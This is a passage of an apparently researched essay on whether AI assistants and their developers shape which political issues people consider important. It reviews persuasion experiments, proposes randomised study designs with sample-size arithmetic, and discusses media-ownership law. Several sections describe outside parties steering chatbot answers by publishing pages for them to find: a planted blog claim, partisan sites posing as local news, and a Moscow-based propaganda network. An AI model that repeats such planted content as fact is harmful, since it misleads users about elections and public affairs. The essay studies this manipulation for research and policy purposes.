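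Chatbots and human messages were about equally persuasive in two experiments. In the first, with 5,198 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state college fees, and for related policies, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. A three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points. In the second, ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did as well as a newer Claude model, or slightly better. But in August 2025, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had a stronger effect than the human message on immigration, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

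Getting people to talk with a chatbot was much harder. The Yale researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and got 55 conversations. They then advertised a $1 payment for having a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that second advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, which is less than 1%. The researchers estimate that the second advertisement would win about 57,000 votes if half of all American adults saw it.

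They also estimated that a chatbot costs $48–74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison is weak because they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in real life, but that an advertisement would keep only 1%, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess of 14% would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7. Their finding that people are hard to recruit is better supported than their cost estimates.

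This obstacle hardly affects developers, because their users arrive with their own questions, while a campaign has to pay for each conversation. However, few of those users' questions concern public affairs.

### Why persuasion doesn't show agenda-setting

The chatbots in the experiments differed from ordinary assistants in relevant ways, so these results do not prove that assistants already shape what people care about.

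The assistants in this research were instructed to take a side, while developers generally tell their assistants to be even-handed on contested subjects. In ordinary use, the user usually chooses the subject, but here the researchers chose it, so a participant who had never thought about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs had to discuss it. The researchers also compared people who heard one side's case with people who did not, whereas an agenda-setting test compares people who heard about different issues.

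The setting differed too. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), and they had no rival sources. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside the laboratory people often choose whether to talk to such a chatbot, hear many competing messages, and can ignore any of them.

Some of these differences could make real assistants more influential. People may be more wary of a chatbot that they know is trying to persuade them than of one that seems only to inform. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they had read beforehand that it might be biased. The experiments also tested only one conversation each, and someone who consults the same assistant every day for years may come to trust it far more.

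The persuasion studies make agenda-setting by assistants more plausible, because they show that people take in what a chatbot tells them and that some of the effect lasts for a month. If Cohen's remark about the press also holds for assistants, those that can change what people think should find it easier to change what people think about. But this is an inference, and an assistant that puts issues in much the same order as the news, as chatbots did in Norway, will not change an agenda its users already have.

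### What newer experiments have measured

Some recent experiments are closer to everyday use, but they too measured opinions rather than what users think important. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes one in which 1,912 Americans read chatbot summaries of historical events such as the Seattle general strike of 1919. The researchers tested both the slant that a model picks up from its training data and a slant that a user had requested. Because it included summaries with no requested slant, this experiment is a better guide to ordinary answers than experiments with bots told to persuade. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), posted in August, reports an experiment on how biased and flattering AI search affects attitudes to ranked-choice voting.

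By early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomly varied what a modern assistant tells people and then asked them which issues matter most. The closest is *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections. Its surveys asked participants which policy issues were most important to them and which policies they supported. Both questions would also work in a study of assistants.

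| Study | What people saw | What the researchers measured | Effect it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resendez and colleagues | Their usual news channel | Whether they named the same top issues as others | Ranking of issues, without random assignment |
| Xu and colleagues | A one-sided AI summary, or none | Attitudes, intentions and policy support | Opinion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A chatbot arguing for a position | Agreement with political statements | Opinion |
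| Lin and colleagues | A chatbot promoting a candidate | Candidate preference and voting intention | Opinion, possibly mixed with priming |
| Chen and colleagues | A chatbot, a human video or an unrelated video | Support for policies | Opinion |

### Newspapers that let a coin decide

The best model for a test outside the laboratory comes from journalism. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (*Science*, 2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them randomise when certain articles appeared. In each round of the experiment, a few outlets agreed to write about the same broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, flipped a coin to decide in which one the articles would run, and used the other as the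 comparison.

They then counted Twitter posts about the policy area nationwide. Over the week of publication, the articles produced extra posts equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. If people usually posted 1,000 times a day about immigration, the articles would add about 630 posts that week, a rise of 9% on the usual 7,000. The effect was similar for both sexes and across political parties and regions.

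Unlike the New Haven experiment, this one left people with all their usual sources, so it shows that coverage still has an effect when rival news is available. It also captured indirect effects, such as people responding to other people's posts. But people may post about an issue without thinking it important, for example to complain that the news covers immigration too much, and those who post about politics are a small and unusual part of the public.

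A developer could copy the design almost exactly. It could pick pairs of similar weeks and, in one randomly chosen week of each pair, have the assistant give housing more prominence when users ask an open question such as "What's happening today?". Daily polls would show whether more people named housing as the most important problem in those weeks than in the others. Outsiders don't control the product, so they need a design that works with volunteers.

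### A test that outsiders could run

Resendez and colleagues suggest that future researchers have different kinds of people use an assistant. Researchers could build a simple app on a commercial model and recruit people to use it for their news for two weeks, asking whatever they like. If a question names a subject, the app answers it normally. If a question leaves the subject open, one randomly chosen group gets answers that lead with housing, another gets answers that lead with crime, and a third gets whatever the model would have chosen. All the stories are real and current.

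The third group is necessary because, with only two, a gap in concern about housing could mean that the housing answers raised concern or that the crime answers lowered it. The app should also log every question and answer to show how often participants ask open questions. If they rarely do, the groups will have seen almost the same answers, and a finding of no effect won't be evidence about the power of emphasis.

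On the day after the two weeks end, participants answer a survey that takes the three effects in order:

1. "What is the most important problem facing the country?", with a blank space for the answer
2. Their views on particular housing and crime policies
3. Ratings of the government on housing, on crime and overall

The open-ended question has to come first, because a question about rent caps would make everyone think of housing. Questions on unrelated subjects also help keep participants from guessing the study's purpose and giving the answer they think the researchers want.

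How many people does this take? Suppose 20% of people would normally name housing, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if housing answers had no effect, the researchers would wrongly report an effect about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so they would detect a real five-point rise four times out of five. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group. With three groups, the study needs about 3,270 people, fewer than the Yale team recruited for either of its experiments.

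### When people can refuse

The app shows how an assistant could affect people who agree to use it. To learn how existing assistants affect the public, researchers would have to compare people who use them for news with similar people who don't. They can't force anyone into either group, but they can encourage people to use an assistant. They might give a random half of participants a free subscription to an ordinary assistant and a daily reminder to ask it for the news, while the other half carries on as before.

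Encouragement works on only some people. If 15% of the second group use an assistant for news anyway and 45% of the encouraged group do, encouragement has raised use by 30 percentage points. If using the assistant makes people five points more likely to name housing, the share who name it will be only 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points higher in the encouraged group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a gap of 1.5 points instead of five takes more than ten times as many people, about 11,500 in each group.

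| Situation | Share naming housing | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the assigned version | 20% against 25% | 1,090 |
| Encouragement raises use by 60 points | 20% against 23% | 2,900 |
| Encouragement raises use by 30 points | 20% against 21.5% | 11,500 |
| Encouragement raises use by 0.9 points, the response to Yale's paid advertisement | 20% against 20.04% | About 13 million |

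The last row shows why researchers can't rely on advertising an assistant and waiting. Strong encouragement saves far more money than it costs. Researchers can also reduce the required sample by asking the open question both before and after the study, so they can adjust for each person's initial answer. If the two answers correlate at 0.5, the required sample falls by a quarter, from 11,500 to about 8,600.

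Researchers must compare everyone who was encouraged with everyone who wasn't. Comparing only the people who took up the offer with those who ignored it would repeat the Dutch survey's problem, since people who accept a free subscription and follow the reminders already differ from those who don't. Dividing the 1.5-point gap by 0.30 gives the five-point effect on the people whom the encouragement persuaded to use the assistant. This works only if the encouragement affects their opinions through the assistant alone. A daily reminder to ask about the news might also send people to newspapers, so the second group should get a reminder to follow the news in their usual way.

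If ordinary assistants mostly repeat the news agenda, people who start using one will hear about the same issues as before, and their priorities won't move. A finding of no effect would then show that developers are not changing the agenda at present, but the app experiment might still show that they could. Researchers should also audit the assistant throughout the study. They should state in advance which issues they expect to rise, because with 20 issues, one is likely to move by chance.

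### How long to wait

The New Haven experiments established only that their effect lasted at least 24 hours. A developer's influence over public priorities would matter much more if it lasted until an election, or if daily use of its assistant kept renewing it.

The persuasion studies give a rough idea of how fast effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month, and Lin's team found slightly more than a third. Effects on issue rankings could fade faster, since each day's news brings other issues that could rank first, whereas an opinion about a tax may go unchallenged for months.

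Studies need more people if the effect fades. If a third of the five-point effect remained after a month, the app experiment would need about 9,300 people per group to detect it, not 1,090. The encouragement study would need about 101,000, because the gap would be only half a point. The figure of a third comes from Lin's follow-up, which compared each person's change after a month with their change straight after the conversation. When the researchers instead compared the groups after a month, the remaining effect on candidate preference was about a quarter of the original, and they could not distinguish it from zero. About 16% of participants had also dropped out by then, so a study like this needs to recruit extra people at the start.

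One way round this is to keep the treatment going. If participants use the app for six months, researchers can ask the open question every few weeks and see whether concern about housing builds up, levels off or returns to normal as people tire of the subject. Prolonged use is also closer to how people use an assistant in real life.

### Conversations between the groups

A participant whose app keeps mentioning housing may bring it up at dinner with a partner in the comparison group, whose concern then rises too. This shrinks the gap between the groups and leads the researchers to underestimate the effect. Because this spillover is part of what makes agenda-setting powerful, they should try to measure it.

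Researchers can put everyone in a household, or a whole town, into the same group. This requires a larger sample, because people in one town have similar concerns and each additional resident adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of participants per town and r measures how alike they are. With 50 participants per town and an r of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the app experiment would need about 2,160 people per group. Researchers could then measure how far concern spreads by comparing households in towns with many participants to households in towns with few. King, Schneer and White avoided the problem of concern spreading between groups by randomising weeks, so that the whole country was in the same group at any time.

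### Experimenting on people's priorities

A successful experiment would change what some people worry about, and through priming it could change how they vote. Waldron reports that the persuasion researchers, who faced a similar problem, randomised which side the chatbot took so that the studies would not shift opinion overall, told participants that they were talking to an AI, and explained everything afterwards. Balancing only partly solves the problem. If 1,000 people become more worried about housing and another 1,000 about crime, the average may barely move, but 2,000 people have still been influenced, and the two issues may benefit different parties.

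The study would be safer if it ran well away from an election and used only accurate stories that a news editor might have led with anyway. Telling participants in advance which issue the app will emphasise would spoil the test, but researchers can tell them beforehand that different people will get different selections of news, and explain afterwards what they received and why.

Consent is a much harder problem when a developer runs a national experiment. King, Schneer and White's readers did not know about the randomisation either, but the outlets were small, the articles were real journalism, and the editors kept control over what they published. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users has a far larger effect if something goes wrong, and a company that learns how much emphasis it takes to make an issue seem important also learns how to do so deliberately. One compromise would be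 to randomise the order of two stories only when they have an almost equal claim to lead the answer, so that nobody gets a worse answer. The company would have to commit in advance to publishing the result, because outsiders would otherwise not know that the experiment had taken place.

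## Working out whose influence an answer carries

An experiment could show that people's priorities follow an assistant's answers without showing whose priorities the answers reflect. An answer that leads with housing may reflect a decision by the developer, how the user asked, or the newspapers whose pages the assistant fetched. It may also reflect a government that limits what those newspapers print, or a campaign that wrote a page for assistants to find. Camargo proved that it is impossible to tell from answers alone which part of a system produced a tilt. Researchers can learn more from experiments in which they change one factor at a time and see whether the answer changes.

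### Changing one ingredient at a time

| Suspected influence | What researchers change | What they keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The wording of the question, or what it reveals about the person asking | Model and pages |
| The news media | The articles the model receives | Question and model |
| People who write for assistants | One page, which they add or remove | Question, model and all other pages |
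| A government | The language of the question, or the country it comes from | Model and the meaning of the question |
| The developer | The company whose assistant answers | Question and, if possible, pages |

A journalist ran a crude version of the third test by publishing a blog post claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features repeated the claim as fact within 24 hours, according to Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*. The post is the obvious cause, but this was an easy test because presumably nobody else had written about his hot-dog eating.

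Outsiders can word a question however they like in the ordinary app, but they can't choose which pages it fetches. To control the pages, they have to use the API, switch off search and paste the same articles into every prompt. That tests the model without the developer's search system, which may do most of the selecting.

Researchers also need to know how much the answers vary when nothing changes. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the spread across ten runs of the same prompt, across 30 wordings of it, and between different models' average answers. If two assistants differ by five points on average but each varies by eight points between runs, a few answers can't establish that the companies differ.

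The software that codes the answers also adds variation. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored identical texts, and 65.6% of the variation in the scores came from the models rather than the texts. About half of that arose because some providers' models consistently gave higher scores than others. A researcher who codes one company's answers with one model and another company's with a different model could easily mistake a difference between the coding models for a difference between the assistants.

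### An invented example with two models

Suppose researchers ask two models what is going on in a city and measure how much of each answer concerns housing. They switch search off and give each model either a conventional prompt or one in which the user mentions renting a flat, along with ten articles from either national or local newspapers. They repeat each of the eight combinations until the averages settle.

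| Prompt | Articles supplied | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | National | 10% | 14% |
| Conventional | Local | 14% | 18% |
| Mentions renting | National | 20% | 24% |
| Mentions renting | Local | 28% | 32% |

Mentioning renting raises the average share for housing from 14% to 26%, a gap of 12 points. Local articles raise it from 17% to 23%, and it is 18% with Model A and 22% with Model B. When an ingredient has two versions, the variance it accounts for is the square of half the gap. That is 6² = 36 for the prompt, 3² = 9 for the articles and 2² = 4 for the model. The variance of all eight figures is 50, so the prompt accounts for 72% of it, the articles for 18% and the model for 8%. The last 2% comes from the prompt and articles acting together, since local articles add four points to housing's share when the prompt is conventional but eight when it mentions renting.

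These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary. Geiß found that most Norwegian voters who asked chatbots about the campaign used conventional prompts. If the researchers tested only those prompts, the figures would be 10, 14, 14 and 18. The articles and the model would then each account for half of the variance, so the model's share would rise from 8% to 50% without any change to either model.

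A split of this kind also measures only differences. If both developers had trained their models never to mention evictions, the choice of model would account for none of the variation in the answers' coverage of the subject, even though the developers had removed it.

### Languages, wordings and models

The largest real experiment of this type concerns viewpoint rather than issue emphasis. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. For every combination, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten that were meant to be neutral. They then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the model's own passages for and against, so they didn't have to decide for themselves where the middle was.

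Of the variation between combinations of language, topic and model, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and model for 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. No language was consistently more conservative than another, so a developer could not correct the tilt with one adjustment per language.

But these differences together made up only 12% of the variation. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, from differently worded prompts. The model's share of the total is therefore about 1.4%. The 88% doesn't necessarily show how much control users have, because the researchers deliberately varied the type of text and the aspect they asked about. A request for a news article focusing on climate mitigation should produce something different from a request about another aspect. The researchers also translated each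 phrase only once, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of their translations.

### Why power may be concentrating in developers

Media lawyers call the power at issue "opinion power", a translation of the German *Meinungsmacht*. In German constitutional law, the term means influence over how individuals and the public form opinions, and the law seeks to keep any one broadcaster from dominating that influence. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020) that social media companies have opinion power of their own, in addition to carrying other people's. She warned that making platforms responsible for policing misinformation could entrench that power by giving them more say over public debate.

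In a 2023 article, Theresa Seipp, Helberger and two colleagues separated this power into three levels. An assistant could affect individual citizens through its answers, and newsrooms through the AI tools that journalists use. It could also affect the whole media system if publishers depended on developers for payments or readers. This framework helps identify influence that a study of answers would miss, such as a newspaper dropping a subject because assistants never cited its coverage.

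The theory concerns what a company can do, while the experiments above measure what its model does now. A developer that had never tried to use its opinion power could have a great deal of it and still account for 1.4% of the variation. The changes to Grok's system prompt are evidence that a developer's staff can alter an assistant's political answers overnight.

A small number of companies have this ability, and ChatGPT had far more users than any other chatbot in Pew's survey. There are also fewer independent systems than brands. Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's own models, including those behind a new Siri, would be based on Gemini models. A user who checks ChatGPT against Copilot may therefore be asking much the same model twice. Products that share a model can still give different answers, since Copilot's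 stayed close to Bing's results in Damião and colleagues' audit.

Independent models agree with one another too. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models 28 questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" They compared the answers with a list of 243 arguments, split almost evenly between the two sides, and recorded which arguments appeared, which remained when answers were limited to 50 words, and how much space each received. On all three measures, every model favoured socially libertarian arguments over authoritarian ones and economically left-wing arguments over right-wing ones.

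The economic result rests on only nine of the questions, and a tilt away from an even split is not always a fault. All eight models tilted the same way, which matters more for developers' power. Competing companies in two countries are unlikely to have coordinated this. They probably trained their models on much of the same text and rated answers by similar standards. If so, no single company chose the tilt, but a user who dislikes it can't avoid it by switching to a rival.

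The outlets the systems cite also partly overlap. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, ranked news sites in each country by visits and by how often each of five AI systems cited them. The median correlation between a system's ranking and the ranking by visits was 0.51. Two systems' rankings correlated with each other at 0.65, but they should correlate at only about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51) if popularity were all the systems had in common.

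The systems must therefore share some bias that news audiences don't. They may use similar search indexes or the same signs of reliability, or the same publishers may have blocked all of them. The citation data come from Ahrefs, a company that tracks search and AI results, and mostly cover American questions in English, so the agreement may be weaker in other languages.

### Why it may not be

Rival assistants can still differ considerably with a correlation of 0.65, and Carragher found that a reader who consults several sees noticeably more varied outlets than one who uses a single assistant. Gemini's citations were 2.08 times as concentrated as visits to the same outlets, compared with 1.23 times for Grok's. Developers also treat official sources differently. The American nonprofit States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states and found that ChatGPT mentioned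 the state's official election website in 39.4% of its answers, compared with 55.6% for Google's AI.

Competition limits a developer's power only if people notice that an assistant's selection of information is skewed and look elsewhere, and they seldom notice an omission. Competition is a better check when journalists and researchers compare assistants' answers and publish the results, since most users won't make the comparison.

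Users can also change the answers they get. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* measured how much answers changed when users mentioned their politics or background. Its baseline was questions about the voting process, where the facts should be the same for everyone. Most models' answers varied noticeably more on questions that concerned the candidates or called for analysis, and GPT-4o was especially sensitive to a user's party. These models are now old, but Geiß found the same kind of shift in the issues that chatbots emphasised in 2025.

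A detail the user mentions counts as steering only if the user meant it to steer the answer. Someone who mentions being a Republican while asking about a ballot deadline has not asked for a Republican's list of issues. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests investigating whether earlier answers also shape the user's next question, but has no data on how often this happens. If an assistant brings up crime on Monday and the user asks about crime on Tuesday, an analysis of Tuesday's conversation alone would credit the user with the subject. Researchers would need to randomise whether Monday's answer mentions crime to find out whether it prompted Tuesday's question.

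Assistants still depend on journalists for anything that has just happened. As Suzgun and colleagues note, a model has to search for fresh news because it occurs after the model's training has ended. This is the strongest reason to doubt that developers set the agenda of breaking news, and it fits the close match between chatbots and the news in Norway. But this dependence gives individual publishers little leverage, because a newspaper that blocks an assistant loses traffic and the assistant can use another source's account.

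Personalisation could instead mean that nobody sets a common agenda. In Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), journalists predicted that AI companies would move in partisan directions to please conservative or liberal customers. The shared tilt that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found suggests that this had not yet happened in the models they tested. If it does, a conservative's assistant might stress border crossings and a liberal's the cost of insulin. Developers would then have less power to focus a whole country on one issue, as a network newscast could, but they would still write the rules that determine what each group sees. They could also apply a change to one group without the other noticing.

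### Partisan sites that look like local news

People who have no control over an assistant can influence its answers by publishing what it is likely to find. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard published an audit in Politico of how chatbots used partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. In 7.7%, a partisan site was the only source the answer itself named. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

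Because the questions concerned known partisan sites, the audit measures how often chatbots cite such a site when it has relevant content. Ordinary voters' questions would probably lead to these sites much less often. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, so it benefits commercially from evidence that users need the ratings.

Comparing chatbots on the same questions helps to separate the sites' influence from the developers'. The percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, of which ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 and Grok in seven. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but Claude's 12 and Gemini's ten are too close to rank. All seven companies' systems had the same web to draw on, so the gap between ChatGPT and Grok must come from how those two companies' systems search, rank or write.

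Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks published much more often, which probably explains the gap. To find out whether chatbots also preferred left-leaning sites, researchers would have to compare each side's citations with the number of relevant articles it had published.

NPR found a similar difference between companies the following month. When its reporters asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published 16 articles, all about McCann (Huo, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026). It belonged to a network of 37 sites whose operators NPR could not identify. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test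 (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). The unknown operators wrote the articles, but OpenAI's system gave them an audience, while Google's products mostly avoided promoting the sites.

### Parties that write for assistants

Open campaigning can work in the same way. Researchers at the Open University of Catalonia asked popular chatbots more than 1,200 questions, such as whom someone worried about unemployment should vote for. The governing Socialist party, PSOE, led the recommendations on every platform. The conservative Partido Popular appeared most often, but the chatbots explicitly chose it in fewer than 30% of cases. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* attributes PSOE's lead to its websites, which had question-and-answer sections and tables that chatbots could easily use and that its rivals' sites largely lacked.

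That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. PSOE also differs from its rivals in its policies and in being the party of government, and models that favour economically left-wing arguments might recommend it whatever its website looked like. Researchers could test the explanation by giving a model every party's programme in the same plain format, then rearranging one party's programme at a time as questions and answers. If the recommendations moved toward whichever party had the question-and-answer format, the layout would be responsible.

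XYZ also reports that Reform UK appeared in up to 88% of Google's AI Overview responses, and attributes this to a flood of online comments from the party's side. But Reform had just been the biggest winner of the UK local elections, so any accurate summary would have mentioned it often. The figure would be more informative if compared with Reform's share of news coverage or of the vote.

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that there is now a "competition for curation" between people trying to get material into AI answers and companies trying not to fall for it. Developers can change which pages their systems rely on, so their power here is largely the power to decide whose attempts at influence succeed.

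### Governments that reach answers through the web

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that publishes false claims mainly to influence chatbots, not human readers. Such efforts now seem to have limited results, at least in English. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots correctly debunked state-backed falsehoods about three-quarters of the time in a test by NPR and NewsGuard. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. Propagandists may therefore have more success with obscure subjects than with famous ones.

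State media can also influence a model through its training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Commercial models also answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of state media, because models also learn from everything else written in each language. The researchers therefore trained one openly available model further on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive. This is much better evidence of influence than the language comparisons, because only the training text changed.

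The amount of state media in the available text varies greatly. It makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles. A developer that filtered it all out might have little Uyghur text left to teach its model the language.

The language of a question also affects which pages an assistant fetches. Carragher studied citations of a country's own outlets in answers to real users' questions from AI Search Arena. State-controlled media received 16.7% of those citations when people asked in that country's language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Most of the difference came from Russia and China. Part of the gap could reflect the questions themselves, since people who write in Russian may ask about different things from people who write in English.

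State outlets received 1.01 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size received 0.61 times theirs. The assistants apparently under-cited commercial outlets more than they over-cited state ones. One possible reason is that commercial publishers have more to lose from assistants and block them more often.

### Governments that make demands of developers

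China's government also regulates assistants directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. They must also keep at least 500 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. These rules are a measurable form of gatekeeping, because a refusal keeps the subject out of the conversation.

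Researchers can partly locate this influence by asking the same questions of a Chinese company's app and of the downloadable version of the same model, running on their own computers. If only the app refuses, the cause is probably a filter or instruction in the service. If both refuse or give the official account, the cause lies in the training and will carry over to any foreign product built on the model.

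As a customer, the American government has put pressure on developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which says federal agencies should buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Companies can satisfy the neutrality requirement largely through disclosure, for example by sharing system prompts and evaluations with the agency.

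The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, and its defenders can say that any customer may specify what it buys. But developers rarely train a separate model for each customer, so a change made to win a government contract could easily reach everyone else. The order also leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral, which gives a company that wants contracts a reason to avoid answers officials might dislike, even accurate ones.

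An audit could ask models from before and after July 2025 the same questions, if the older ones were still available. A shift in the answers would not settle whether the order caused it, since companies also had commercial reasons to seem less left-wing to their users. Comparing companies that sell to the federal government with companies that don't, over the same months, would give better evidence, as would internal instructions that mention the order.

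## Limits on ownership and duties to carry other voices

President Trump's order on "woke AI" sets standards for what a model may say. Lawmakers who worried about the power of editors and broadcasters usually tried to avoid judging content, because a government that judges content gains some of the power it wants to limit. They preferred structural rules that limited how much of the media one owner could control or made distributors carry programmes they had not chosen.

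### Newspapers and television stations under one owner

In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, barred companies from acquiring a radio or television station in a community where they published a daily newspaper. Its reasoning resembled gatekeeping theory, since it held that ownership brings "the power to select, to edit". The FCC had found no pattern of abuse by existing joint owners, but thought "even a small gain in diversity" worth pursuing. Breaking up existing companies would have disrupted service, so it ordered sales in only 16 cases, all in places where one company owned the only daily paper and either the only broadcast station or the only television station.

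The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1978, rejecting newspaper owners' argument that it violated their right to free speech. The Court reasoned that broadcast frequencies are limited, so nobody has a right to broadcast comparable to the right to publish, and the FCC could prefer applicants who would add a new voice. This reasoning doesn't extend to assistants, because developers don't need a frequency or a licence.

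The ban's benefits were hard to prove. *Viewpoint Diversity in Cross-Owned Newspapers and Television Stations* (Pritchard, 2002) examined how ten newspaper and television pairs that were exempt from the ban covered the last 15 days of the 2000 presidential campaign. Researchers judged whether each item would incline an undecided voter towards Bush or Gore. In five pairs, the newspaper's overall slant differed noticeably from the station's. In New York, News Corporation's *Post* clearly favoured Bush while its station was almost neutral. But some of the television figures rest on very few items (23 in Phoenix). A paper and a station can also favour different candidates while covering the same issues, so the study provides little evidence about agenda-setting.

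The FCC repealed the ban in 2017, arguing that cable and the internet had given people many other sources. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously found the decision reasonable.

A separate rule limited the size of national television groups. It allowed each owner three stations in 1941, and the limit rose in steps until Congress set it in 2004 at stations reaching 39% of television households. On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted to replace the cap with case-by-case review. Gomez (2026) argued in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that only Congress could change the cap. Lawsuits may yet restore it. Unions and nonprofit groups asked a federal appeals court in late November to suspend the repeal (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*), and pay-TV groups have brought similar challenges in another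 court (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

Two of the arguments for repeal bear on assistants. Broadcasters objected that the cap counted households in a station's market whether or not anyone there watched, and the FCC cited their objection in a draft of its decision, *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026). A cap on an assistant's registered users would likewise count people whether or not they used it. The FCC itself argued that the variety of views available to a viewer depends on the stations in her own town, and isn't affected by whether their owners also broadcast elsewhere. That is a fair point about local television, but an assistant is the same product in every town, so its local and national shares are much the same.

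Research on television groups suggests that ownership affects news coverage in ways that are hard to predict. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined local newscasts before and after the three largest groups bought stations, and compared them with newscasts at stations that had not changed hands. Mentions of local places and politicians fell by around 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar bought one, and did not change significantly after Gray did. Viewers did not leave the Sinclair stations, which weakens the case for relying on audiences to discipline an owner who changes the agenda.

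The purchases did not measurably change what people knew about their representatives in Congress. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the other stations in each town, which the FCC's local ownership rules helped keep independent. By analogy, how well an assistant's users are protected depends on how many independent systems they actually consult.

An ownership cap stops a company from collecting outlets. ChatGPT is a single product that grew because people chose it, so OpenAI has no second outlet to sell, and a cap on users would mean turning people away. A ban on owning certain businesses together would fit better. Musk controls both X and Grok, and Google owns the leading search engine, the Android phone system and Gemini. A rule could stop the owner of a dominant assistant from buying a large news publisher, but it would also have to cover contracts. OpenAI's licensing deal with Axel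 Springer may have made *Welt* and *Bild* more prominent in ChatGPT without either company buying the other.

### Fox, Sky and the political agenda

In Britain, a minister can intervene in individual media mergers. The legal test is whether enough different people would still control the media serving each audience. Ofcom reports first, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates in depth if the minister refers the case.

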